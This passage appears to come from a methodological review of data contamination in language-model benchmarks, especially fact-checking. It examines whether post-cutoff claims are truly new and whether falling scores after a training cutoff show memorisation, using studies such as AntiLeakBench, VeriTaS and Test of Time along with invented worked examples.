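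The result covers only one of TruthfulQA's many categories, and only the questions in it that its creators had not filtered by whether GPT-3 got them wrong. Matching sets are also hard to make. GSM1k, another group's imitation of the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, did not match the original closely enough to pass Haimes and colleagues' tests. In addition, a retro-holdout is reliable only for models whose training cutoff precedes its publication. Parts of the new TruthfulQA set went online on 1 January 2024, which rules out all current models.

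### Questions whose answer has changed

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, instead required new facts, even if the questions were old. They criticised LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and similar projects for collecting recent material without checking that its content was new, since a recent exam question or programming problem may have been republished from an older source. Their benchmark includes a question only if its correct answer changed after the model's cutoff.

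A program takes the answers from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. For the subject Lionel Messi and the relation "member of sports team", the object changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023, so "What sports team is Messi a member of?" has a new answer for a model with an earlier cutoff. If a player leaves a team and later returns, the program discards the question, because the old answer would be right again. The program also finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and gives it to the model to read. No human has to write or label anything, and when people checked a sample, about 97% of the answers were correct.

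In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer. As the questions moved past Mistral-Nemo's cutoff, the share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5% and the share of outdated ones rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, even though the article the model was given contained the right answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores. But memory also lowers scores after the cutoff, because the model has learned an answer that contradicts the article. A question about an event that didn't change an earlier answer, such as a flood, would avoid this problem, but the method cannot produce one.

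Wu and colleagues call their benchmark "strictly contamination-free". It excludes most old facts, but Wikidata's start dates can fall after the news came out. Clubs and governments often announce appointments weeks before they begin, so a model may have read about a change that officially took place after its cutoff.

Later projects use simpler rules that do not require an earlier answer. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a claim as new if the event it describes happened after the cutoff, and keeps only claims that are new for every model in the test. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical studies, dates each paper by its first appearance anywhere, including on preprint servers, where researchers post papers before a journal accepts them. This rule excluded 95 candidates that would have looked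 new by journal date alone.

Such rules catch a republished study but miss a new claim that follows from old facts. The claim "Norhaven's market square this morning" describes a supposed event of November 2025, and only someone who knows the photograph's history can tell that the evidence against it dates from 2014. He and colleagues therefore examined each model's existing knowledge of each claim, and flagged 17% to 29% of their claims from late 2025 as potentially contaminated.

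## How many newly published claims were already answerable?

A claim published after the cutoff was already answerable if facts public before the cutoff are enough to judge it. The method used by He and colleagues flagged 17% to 29% of claims as already answerable, but it probably flags many claims wrongly and misses many others.

### Writing a fact-check from memory

The 901 claims in ClaimReview2025Q4 came from ClaimReview, a standard format in which fact-checking organisations publish their verdicts so that search engines can read them. He and colleagues removed duplicates and had GPT-4o-Mini discard claims that were incomplete or gave away the verdict, for example by starting with "a fake video". Each of the six models then wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. GPT-4o-Mini extracted one list of evidence from the model's article and another from the fact-checkers'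 article, leaving out sentences that only repeated the claim.

To compare the lists, a program rates the similarity of each statement in one list to each statement in the other. It then pairs statements across the lists, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The claim's score is this total divided by the number of statements in the fact-checkers' list.

The example is the November 2025 post claiming that anyone may build houses on Norhaven's flood plain. The table's columns are three statements from an imaginary professional fact-check, its rows are three statements from a model's article, and the similarities between them are invented.

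| Model's statement | A 1998 by-law forbids houses there | The council refused a builder in 2019 | The council confirmed in November 2025 that the by-law still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norhaven banned houses on its flood plain in 1998 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The council turned down a building firm in 2019 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Houses on flood plains cost more to insure | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

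The best matching runs down the diagonal and adds up to 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 2.05, so the score is 2.05 / 3 = 0.68.

He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. METEOR mainly compares the words of two statements, while two embedding models, Gemma-Emb-0.3B and Qwen3-Emb-0.6B, compare their content. The threshold is 0.25 for METEOR and 0.6 for the embedding models, so the Norhaven claim, at 0.68, would pass an embedding threshold. Only claims that reach all three thresholds count toward the range of 17.09% to 29.30%.

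The example also shows how the score can go wrong. The model's remark about insurance has nothing to do with Norhaven, but without it the score would be 1.75 / 3 = 0.58, just below the threshold. He and colleagues divide by the length of the fact-checkers' list so that a long article does not score well just for its length, but an extra statement can still raise the score and never lowers it. A wrong date may also barely reduce the score, because sentences that differ only in a number usually have similar embeddings.

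The score can also be low for a model that could already reach the right verdict. A model that recalled only the by-law could refute the post, but its score would be 0.90 / 3 = 0.30. The score measures how much of the fact-checkers' evidence a model reproduces, and one fact is sometimes enough for a verdict. Asking each model for a verdict without search would be a more direct test, although a model that always guessed "refuted" would often be right.

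In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a different test for prior knowledge on three static benchmarks. They counted a claim as matched if at least one sentence in the model's text had to be true given the human evidence. A sentence with a wrong date would fail this test, but a vague one such as "Norhaven has building rules" could pass. On AVeriTeC, the matched share ranged from 37% to 68% across seven models and two ways of prompting them. Such counts therefore depend heavily on the model and prompt, even when the claims are the same.

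### Old facts in new claims

He and colleagues describe four claims that passed every threshold for all six models. Three of them concern older facts. One, from 1 November 2025, was that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat anyone, whatever their immigration status. That law, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act, has its own Wikipedia article. Another, from Christmas Day, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The town was Scarborough, and the BBC had covered the story in 2022. The third, that UK residents over 60 could claim a free TV licence for life, was false. Since 2020 the BBC has paid for free licences only for households with someone over 75 who receives Pension Credit, a state benefit.

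A model can judge some of these claims from memory more safely than others. Events in 2025 could not change what Reagan signed in 1986 or what Scarborough did in 2022. But the government or the BBC could have changed the licence rules after the cutoff, so a model that relies on the rules it learned is assuming they are still in force. That assumption was correct here, but a careful fact-checker would have looked up the current rules.

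The fourth claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could cast doubt on it by combining two old facts. Trump was born on 20 March 2006, and the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, so he would be too young to serve. The professional fact-check used the same two facts. But someone who is ineligible can still announce a run, so only news from November 2025 could settle whether he had. A high score for matching evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the old facts fully answer the claim.

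Claims that can be answered by combining facts are harder for a tester to screen out. A search of older news would turn up the Scarborough story but no earlier report of a Senate run, so the tester would have to think of the age rule first. A better reasoner can also combine more facts, so a claim may be answerable for one model but not for another with the same knowledge.

He and colleagues selected these four claims because every model scored highly on them. They show how a new claim can be answerable, but not how many of the flagged claims restate old facts and how many combine them.

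### Scores on flagged and unflagged claims

To test whether prior knowledge improves results, He and colleagues ran each model inside DEFAME, a fact-checking system in which the model decides what to search for, reads the pages it finds and gives a verdict. They compared each model's scores on the claims flagged for it with its scores on the rest. Both groups of claims come from the same three months, so changes in the news over time cannot explain the difference. This is an advantage over Rothermel and colleagues' comparison of claims from before and after a cutoff.

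| Model | Cutoff | Share flagged | Accuracy, flagged / other claims | Macro-F1, flagged / other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 61.04% / 52.88% | 57.68% / 52.81% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 65.22% / 55.62% | 56.41% / 46.82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 71.36% / 60.86% | 61.07% / 52.50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 74.59% / 66.81% | 61.22% / 49.88% |
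| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 57.92% / 52.92% | 54.79% / 52.57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Unknown | 29.30% | 74.62% / 63.74% | 57.48% / 47.16% |

All six models did better on their flagged claims, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, but this is weak evidence that they gained nothing. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 8.2 points, more than the 7.8 points that were significant for Gemini 3.0 Flash. GPT-5.2 had only 154 flagged claims, so chance could more easily have produced its difference.

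The flagged claims raise overall accuracy by much less than these gaps, because most claims are unflagged. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy on all 901 claims works out at about 68.4%, only 1.6 points above its accuracy on the unflagged ones. Leaving out the flagged claims would lower the six models' accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points.

He and colleagues also conclude that contamination can change the ranking of models. Gemini 3.0 Flash has the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 on the others. But each model has its own set of flagged claims, so the models were scored on different sets of questions. On the unflagged claims, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are also within about 0.3 points of one another, too close to rank confidently.

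Flagged claims may be easier, because widely documented facts are more likely to appear in training data and easier to find on the web. He and colleagues checked that the flagged and unflagged claims were similar in topic and style by comparing their embeddings. The average similarity was 88.2% within the flagged group, 89.9% within the unflagged group and 87.9% between the two. That rules out a large difference in subject matter, but two claims on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty.

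The same two explanations could account for how the models searched. He and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano classify each change between consecutive search queries by Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Qwen3.5 switched to a different aspect of the topic 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 1.22 and 1.54. The models narrowed, broadened and repeated their queries about equally often in both groups of claims. He and colleagues infer that prior knowledge leads a model to the right evidence sooner. But a model with no prior knowledge could also find the evidence sooner on a well-documented topic, because its first query would return a good page.

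Yoon and colleagues also faced this problem when they studied systems that ask a model to write a passage about the claim and then add it to the search query. With GPT-4o-mini writing the passages for AVeriTeC, macro-F1 was 38.3% on matched claims and 27.6% on unmatched ones. Plain keyword search scored 32.0% on all the claims together. The passages therefore appear to lower the score when the model lacks the evidence, but if the unmatched claims are harder, keyword search would also score lower on them.

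Comparing two models on the same claims would help separate the effect of prior knowledge from the effect of difficulty. If prior knowledge matters, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 should each do relatively better on the claims flagged only for that model, however easy the claims are. He and colleagues have the flags for this comparison but report only differences within each model.

### How accurate is the flag?

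To choose the embedding threshold, He and colleagues had two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking label 180 of the claims as contaminated or not. The two agreed on 97.8% of them and settled the rest by discussion. At a threshold of 0.6, Gemma-Emb-0.3B agreed with the human labels on 75.6% of the claims and Qwen3-Emb-0.6B agreed on 82.2%. The researchers picked 0.6 because it fitted these labels best, so agreement on new claims would probably be slightly lower. Each claim also had only one human label, although whether a claim is contaminated depends on the model.

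At those rates, the two embedding measures would mislabel about 220 and 160 of the 901 claims, while the flagged groups contain only 154 to 264 claims. Requiring all three measures to agree should remove many false flags, but it also makes the method miss more claims. The percentages may also overstate how well the measures work. If the annotators had marked 30% of the sample as contaminated, a method that flagged nothing would have agreed with them 70% of the time.

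Average scores suggest that a model can get close to the threshold with little relevant knowledge. On the embedding measures, the models averaged 62% to 67% on AVeriTeC, whose claims predate every known cutoff by years, and still averaged 53% to 60% on the claims from late 2025. Two texts about the same subject have much in common even if one contains no useful evidence. A control with invented claims would show how high a model can score when there is nothing to know.

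The results for OpenAI's two models also suggest that the flagged share reflects more than knowledge. GPT-4o-Mini is smaller than GPT-5.2 and its cutoff is almost two years earlier, yet its flagged share is higher, at 22.97% compared with 17.09%. Most of the difference comes from METEOR, which puts 32.52% of claims above its threshold for GPT-4o-Mini and 22.31% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead on Qwen3-Emb-0.6B. GPT-4o-Mini may write more like a journalist. It also extracted the evidence from all the articles, and may have done this better for the articles it wrote itself.

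He and colleagues repeated the extraction with GPT-5-Nano for three of the models and found similar average scores but a different ranking. Qwen3.5 had the highest average on all three measures with the original extractor, but Gemini 3.0 Pro did with GPT-5-Nano. The differences are small, so the finding that Qwen3.5 is the most contaminated model may depend on the extractor.

The 29.30% at the top of the range also comes from Qwen3.5. This model has no known cutoff, and He and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may include pages from late 2025. Some of its flagged claims may therefore be new information that leaked into its training data. For the four models with known cutoffs, the range is 17.09% to 22.97%.

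The count depends even more on the rule for combining the measures. For a final, stricter comparison, He and colleagues kept only claims that stayed below every threshold for all six models. This rule excluded 83% of the claims, leaving 154 of 901. One high score on any measure for any model removes a claim, which makes false alarms much more likely. The rule gives a cautious test set but a poor estimate of how many claims were answerable.

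Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of the 154 remaining claims, or 68.18%. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore be more accurate than even the best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which got 98 right, or 63.64%. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found a similar imbalance among 214,646 ClaimReview claims from 2019 to 2024, of which fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false or misleading and 4.3% true or mostly true.

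The models score between 39.14% and 55.93% on macro-F1, while always answering "refuted" would score only 27%, so they distinguish between the labels to some extent. But the set has only 19 supported claims, which determine a third of the macro-F1, so a few answers could change the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest score, 55.93%, compared with 54.79% on the claims flagged as contaminated, so removing every suspect claim did not lower its score.

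### Claims that fact-checkers have seen before

Some newly published claims were already answerable because fact-checkers had judged the same rumour before. *Lost in translation* (2025) looked for such repeats among 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages by linking those with similar embeddings. It found that 10.26% concerned a claim that fact-checkers had examined more than once. An earlier version of the analysis gave 11.7%, using a similarity threshold of 0.875. The share would have been 32.4% with a threshold of 0.8 and 7.1% with 0.9.

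These shares include the first check of each claim, which isn't a repeat. In the earlier version, the average group of linked fact-checks had 2.52 members, so about 60% of the linked fact-checks were repeats. Counting only the repeats reduces the 11.7% to about 7%.

Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, found fewer repeats among 118,112 English fact-checks by 39 organisations. They labelled 1,000 pairs of claims by hand and chose a threshold at which 95% of the matches were correct. They found 7,327 fact-checks of claims that several organisations had examined. Excluding the first check of each claim leaves 4,350, or 3.7% of all the fact-checks. This count leaves out claims rechecked only by the same organisation, and a threshold strict enough to avoid false matches also misses real ones.

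Repeats were more common during the pandemic. In *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked*, Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton (2021) examined 10,381 debunks from 2020 and found that 10.3% followed a similar one by another organisation. In March, for instance, fact-checkers in Spain refuted the claim that alkaline food eliminates the coronavirus. Others refuted it in Indonesia and the United States in April, in Turkey in September and in Brazil in December. For 627 of the 1,070 repeats, no earlier debunk existed in the same language. A count limited to English, such as the one in *FACTors*, would miss such repeats, but the earlier debunk may be in the training data of a model trained on many languages.

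Researchers have also built tools to find earlier fact-checks, mainly to save fact-checkers work. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as ranking old fact-checks so that the ones that help verify a new claim come first, which covers more than finding the same claim in other words. For example, it pairs the remark "Hillary wants to give amnesty", from the 2016 presidential debates, with a fact-check of the claim that Hillary Clinton wanted open borders. In a sample of 100 such pairs from the website PolitiFact, 48 were too different for simple text matching to connect.

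Newer systems do well at this task. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a competition to find earlier fact-checks for social media posts, the best system put a correct fact-check among its first ten results for 96% of posts when both were in the same language, and for 86% when they could be in different languages. But every post in the test had a matching fact-check, so these results do not measure whether a system can recognise when there is no match, which it would need to do to identify new claims. A tester could search the fact-checks from before a model's cutoff for each newly published claim, but someone would still have to read the top results.

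### How many repeats cross a cutoff?

A repeated claim is a problem for a post-cutoff test only if an earlier fact-check came out before the cutoff. Most repeats follow quickly. Singh and colleagues counted 884 pairs of debunks published no more than a week apart and nearly 300 more published one to two weeks apart. In the earlier version of *Lost in translation*, 68% of linked fact-checks were published within three weeks of each other.

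Suppose a benchmark starts collecting claims three weeks after a model's cutoff. If 7% of its claims repeat an earlier one, and 32% of those repeats come more than three weeks after the original, then roughly 2% of its claims repeat one from before the cutoff, or about 20 in a set of 901. Using the share of repeats in *FACTors* instead of 7% would give about 11. Most of the claims from late 2025 came more than three weeks after GPT-5.2's cutoff at the end of August, so the number for that model should be lower still.

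The true number could be higher. The 32% refers to pairs of fact-checks, and a recurring claim may have one recent predecessor and another from long before the cutoff, as with the Brazilian debunk of December 2020. *Lost in translation* also found that claims gradually change as they spread, which makes matching less effective over time. A similarity search is therefore most likely to miss the repeats that cross a cutoff.

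Even three times as many repeats would be only about 6% of claims, well below the 17% or more that He and colleagues flagged. If their figures are roughly right, most already answerable claims had never been fact-checked before. The 1986 law and the Senate's age rule fit this pattern, since a model could have learned about both from an encyclopedia.

Testers can reduce repeats by choosing claims from long after the cutoff, because most rumours return within weeks. Waiting helps much less with claims that depend on permanent facts. A model trained in 2025 could still fact-check a 2030 post about what Reagan signed.

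## Does a lower score after the cutoff show that the later items are new?

Testers need separate evidence to show that a model had memorised items from before its cutoff and that later items are new to it. They often compare its scores on the two sets and tend to draw both conclusions when the score falls, but scores can fall for other reasons, and memorised items don't always cause a fall.

Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of the claims whose background it knows and 60% of the others. It knows the background of 80% of the claims from before its cutoff and 25% of those from after it, so its accuracy falls from 84% to 67.5%. The later claims are not all new, because the model already knew the background of a quarter of them, a share within the range that He and colleagues found. The model has not necessarily memorised the earlier claims, because it may know their background from ordinary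 news without having read any fact-checks. If the unfamiliar later claims were easier and the model judged 82% of them correctly, its accuracy would stay at 84% despite the difference in knowledge.

### Rising errors in VeriTaS

In fact-checking, the best evidence of a fall comes from VeriTaS, a benchmark that Rothermel and colleagues extend every quarter. It has 1,000 claims for each quarter from early 2020 to March 2026. A program collects new fact-checks, keeps those from recognised organisations, and looks for the original post with its images or videos. Language models then rewrite the claim as a self-contained statement. Four models read the fact-checkers' article and convert the verdict into a score from −1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), with 0 for not enough information. The program averages the four scores and discards claims for which they differ widely. When people scored 204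 of the claims, their scores fell in the same broad category as the program's, out of three, 97.5% of the time.

Fact-checkers rarely publish checks of acceptable claims, so language models also write corrected versions of unacceptable ones. These corrections replace the originals until half of each quarter's claims are acceptable. Rothermel and colleagues had only 147 acceptable claims that people had made, so nearly all the acceptable ones are corrections. Models might recognise corrections by their style, but the two models tested did not consistently do better on them. GPT-5.2's average squared error was 0.46 on corrections and 0.58 on original acceptable claims, while Gemini 3 Pro's was about 0.27 and 0.26. A correction can also contain an old fact. For example, the false caption "Norhaven's market square this morning" might become "Eastmere's market square in March 2014", and the benchmark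 would still date the correction to November 2025.

Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models without web search on 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter. They measured squared error, which is 4 for a completely wrong verdict and averages about 1 for always answering "not enough information". The models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 before their cutoffs to above 0.8 after, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Recent quarters contain more videos, which are harder for most models, but errors also rose on text-only claims. Rothermel and colleagues conclude that the models had learned earlier claims and verdicts in training.

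The 0.6 cannot be the average for all claims from before the cutoffs, because the eight models' average error on the whole set, including later claims, is 0.49. It may apply to the months just before the cutoffs, in which case errors were already rising before the training data ended.

The newest claims may also be harder. On the 1,000 claims from early 2026, the eight models' average error without search was 0.72, which is 0.23 higher than on the full set of 2,500 claims. When the models could search for pages from before each claim, their average error was still 0.10 higher on the newest claims (0.45 compared with 0.35). The claims from that quarter also had more images and videos, because Rothermel and colleagues had improved their download tool.

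Most of the errors are on acceptable claims. For early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error without search was 1.21 on acceptable claims and 0.05 on unacceptable ones. The model tends to reject claims it cannot confirm, which greatly raises its average error when half the claims are acceptable. If 95% of the claims were unacceptable, as in many collections of fact-checks, its average error would be about 0.11. A model can therefore lack information about events after its cutoff and still score well on a test made up mostly of false claims.

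### Fact-checking without a fall

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge 3,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2022. Both models had a cutoff of September 2021. Accuracy rose from earlier to later claims, with and without Google search, and did not suddenly fall after the cutoff. They suggest that OpenAI's later tuning on human feedback may have given the models information about recent events.

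Changes in the claims could also explain the rise. Without search, GPT-4 correctly classified 92% of "pants on fire" claims as true or false, but only 52% of half-true ones. The sample has 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, but the ratings are not balanced within each year, so a growing share of blatant falsehoods would raise accuracy. The main curve is a yearly moving average, which would make a sudden fall look gradual. The claims also end about 15 months after the cutoff.

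*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found higher accuracy on claims from after the cutoff, using a much larger set of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5 scored 66% on earlier claims and 80% on later ones, and GPT-4o scored 73% and 80%. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models gained five points, while the larger stayed at about 55%. GPT-3.5 still made fewer errors on newer claims in a statistical analysis that accounted for language, rating and whether a claim was worded as fact or opinion.

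However, the claims up to 2020 come from an older collection and the rest from ClaimReview. For GPT-3.5, whose cutoff is September 2021, comparing earlier and later claims therefore largely means comparing two sources. The models could also decline to give a verdict, and GPT-4o did so 43% of the time. Its accuracy covers only the claims it judged. If a model declines when it knows nothing about an event, the later claims it does judge will be easier than average.

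Saju and colleagues acknowledge that a claim made after the cutoff may concern an earlier event. They also suspect that the models judge claims partly by their wording. All five models did better on claims worded as opinions than on claims worded as facts (77% against 58% for GPT-3.5). A model can judge wording without knowing about the event, so the score of a model that relies on it would probably change little at the cutoff.

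In Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, three open models had lower F1 scores for true claims from 2024 than for those from earlier years, and higher F1 scores for false claims. But the 2024 sample has 30 true and 470 false claims, while the sample for each year from 2013 to 2023 has 25 of each.

That difference alone can produce the pattern. A model that always recognises 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones would have an F1 of 0.67 for true claims and 0.73 for false ones on the balanced sample. On the 2024 sample, the same model would get 0.25 and 0.88, because its mistakes on 470 false claims would greatly outnumber the true claims it recognises. VeriTaS avoids this problem by balancing the labels in every quarter, so its rise in error is more informative than any of these three results.

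### Prediction markets before and after the cutoff

Forecasting scores can also stay level. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The models received only the question and had no search tools. The "before" questions were settled by the end of 2024 and the "after" questions from 30 June 2025 onwards. In the table, the prominence gap is the Brier score on the most traded third of questions minus the score on the least traded third. A negative gap means the model did better on prominent events.

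| Model | Cutoff listed | Brier score, before / after | Prominence gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 / 0.186 | −0.026 / +0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 / 0.189 | −0.005 / +0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 / 0.183 | −0.006 / +0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 / 0.192 | −0.014 / +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About October 2023 | 0.264 / 0.234 | +0.022 / 0.000 |
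| Qwen2.5-32B | About October 2023 | 0.231 / 0.210 | −0.018 / +0.014 |

Every Claude model scored slightly better on the later questions, by at most about 0.03. Those questions were easier in one respect, because their outcomes were less evenly split between yes and no. A forecaster who always stated the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.233 on the earlier questions given to Opus and 0.215 on the later ones. Opus scored 0.207 and 0.193, so its lead over this method hardly changed.

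The steady Brier score also combines two opposite changes. On later questions, Opus was worse at separating events that happened from those that did not, as one would expect if memory no longer helped it. But its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, which made up for most of the loss.

Before the cutoff, all four Claude models did better on prominent events than on obscure ones, and after it they did better on the obscure ones. Li, Li and Cong attribute this reversal to memory, because a model is most likely to have learned widely reported outcomes. But Qwen2.5-32B shows the same reversal, and by their account both periods fall after its cutoff, so it cannot have remembered the outcomes in either. The gap between its scores on prominent and obscure events changes by 0.032, more than for any Claude model except Sonnet 4.5. The prominent, heavily traded questions may have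 become harder relative to the rest.

The boundary between the periods is also too early for three of the Claude models, whose listed cutoffs are later than 30 June 2025. The problem is largest for Sonnet 4.6, because at least 480 of its 1,152 "after" questions were settled before its cutoff but after Sonnet 4.5's. If Sonnet 4.6 remembered many of those outcomes, it should have beaten Sonnet 4.5. Instead, its Brier score on all 1,152 questions was 0.004 worse, a difference that chance could explain. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty between the periods cannot explain why no large benefit from memory appeared.

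### The same papers in two question formats

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) examined whether a fall in scores after the cutoff depends on how testers write the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions with one definite answer that needed more than five steps of reasoning. After filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained. They tested eight models from four developers, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025.

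On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. It rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The average rise was 3.6 points in physics but 0.8 in mathematics. The interval is calculated as if the 16 results were independent, but all the models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial theorems, which would make the later questions easier.

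They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. The model o4-mini removed five meaningful words or phrases from each abstract, and the tested models had to restore them. On 400 of the papers, the accuracy of three models fell by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points after the cutoff. Chance could produce differences of that size with about 2,000 blanks. Accuracy fell more, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, for three other models on abstracts from RealMath, an earlier benchmark. Two automatic measures of overlap between the models' answers and the missing words gave similar results. Scores fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

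Having read an abstract directly helps a model fill in its missing words, but may help little with a long calculation based on one of the paper's theorems. So even if a model has read all the earlier papers, its score could fall after the cutoff only on fill-in-the-blank questions.

The next experiment used 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers had o4-mini change the names, setting and test values in each problem while keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on the later problems in their original form, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

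This result supports the view that the models had memorised some of the earlier problems. If the later problems had needed harder methods, the fall in scores should have remained after the rewriting, because each problem still required the same method. This argument assumes that the rewriting changed the difficulty of earlier and later problems equally. The result also provides little evidence about whether the later problems were new.

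Rewording had a smaller effect on questions about news. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from dated events on Wikipedia, then had o4-mini reword the questions but not the options. GPT-3.5's drop in score after the cutoff shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8, and GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 to 5.0. Someone who knows who won an election can answer the question in any wording, so rewording should not remove a drop caused by missing knowledge.

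Finally, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. They applied the method to OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public, and chose 40 papers from those data. For each paper they wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question, then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their estimated influence on the answers.

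For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three every time. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first in 17.5% of cases and in the top three in 25%. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the lower rankings for the reasoning questions do not mean that the papers were new to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that there may be contamination even when scores do not fall. The rankings are weaker evidence that the model recalled the abstracts, because a document may rank highly just for sharing words with the question. The experiment also covers only 40 papers and one fairly small model.

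### Harder questions or thinner knowledge?

Testers can check whether later questions are harder by giving the earlier and later questions to an older model trained before both periods. Li and colleagues did this with the financial questions in *FinCutBench*, using four Qwen2.5 models released before the months under comparison. Every month had the same mix of question types, so a change in the mix could not affect the results. From the first four months to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points and the older models' by 3.9. In the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its accuracy fell by 46.8 points and the older models' by 3.3. Harder questions therefore explain little of the fall, unless the Qwen models already scored so close to chance that their accuracy could hardly drop.

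Without such a comparison, a tester can easily mistake harder questions for new ones. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models did worse on recently posted puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 points. But three had cutoffs in June 2026, later than the "new" puzzles, and two of these had some of the largest falls (24 points for Grok 4.7 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5). Most of the other falls could be due to chance, because there were only 56 recent puzzles.

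A steady or rising score after the cutoff doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination, either. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, treats the lack of a consistent fall as a sign that contamination is unlikely. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on questions from before its cutoff and 72.6% on those from after it. Not having seen a question cannot make a model better at answering it, so the later questions were probably easier for GPT-5.2, and that could hide any benefit from having seen the earlier ones.

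*FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover scientific findings, compares earlier and later tasks within the same difficulty class. An agent using o4-mini scored lower on later easy tasks than on earlier ones (42.1 versus 64.6), but slightly higher on later medium and hard tasks. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so the margins of error are wide.

Scores can also fall because of staleness, a model's thin or outdated knowledge of recent developments. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for particular versions of software libraries. On one group of tasks, scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Because the decline began before the cutoff and a second group of tasks showed no decline, *LibEvoBench* attributes it to how much code for each version existed by training time.

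A model can also answer wrongly because its knowledge is out of date, as with AntiLeakBench's questions about facts that have changed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, by at most 3.99%, and names both contamination and outdated knowledge as causes. Its comparison cannot separate the two, because either would result in lower scores on later cases than on earlier ones.

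The table lists the rival explanations that each study's design excludes and those that remain.

| Study | Result after the cutoff | Excluded | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothermel and colleagues | Higher error | More videos; a changing share of false claims | Harder claims, new topics, staleness |
| Quelle and Bovet | No sudden fall | None | Easier claims, a changing mix of ratings, later tuning |
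| Saju and colleagues | Mostly higher accuracy | For GPT-3.5, changes in language, rating and fact or opinion wording | A change of source, refusals, other wording cues |
| Fontana and colleagues | Worse on true claims, better on false ones | None | A much smaller share of true claims |
| Li, Li and Cong | Slightly better forecasts | Different questions, when comparing the two Sonnet models | Easier questions, new topics |
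| Zhang and colleagues | Depends on the question format | Different source papers, as the reason the formats differ | Easier theorems; chance in the smaller falls |
| Li and colleagues | Large fall | A changing mix of question types; mostly, harder questions | Staleness |
| *LibEvoBench* | Further fall on one group of tasks | The cutoff as the sole cause | Harder tasks in newer versions |

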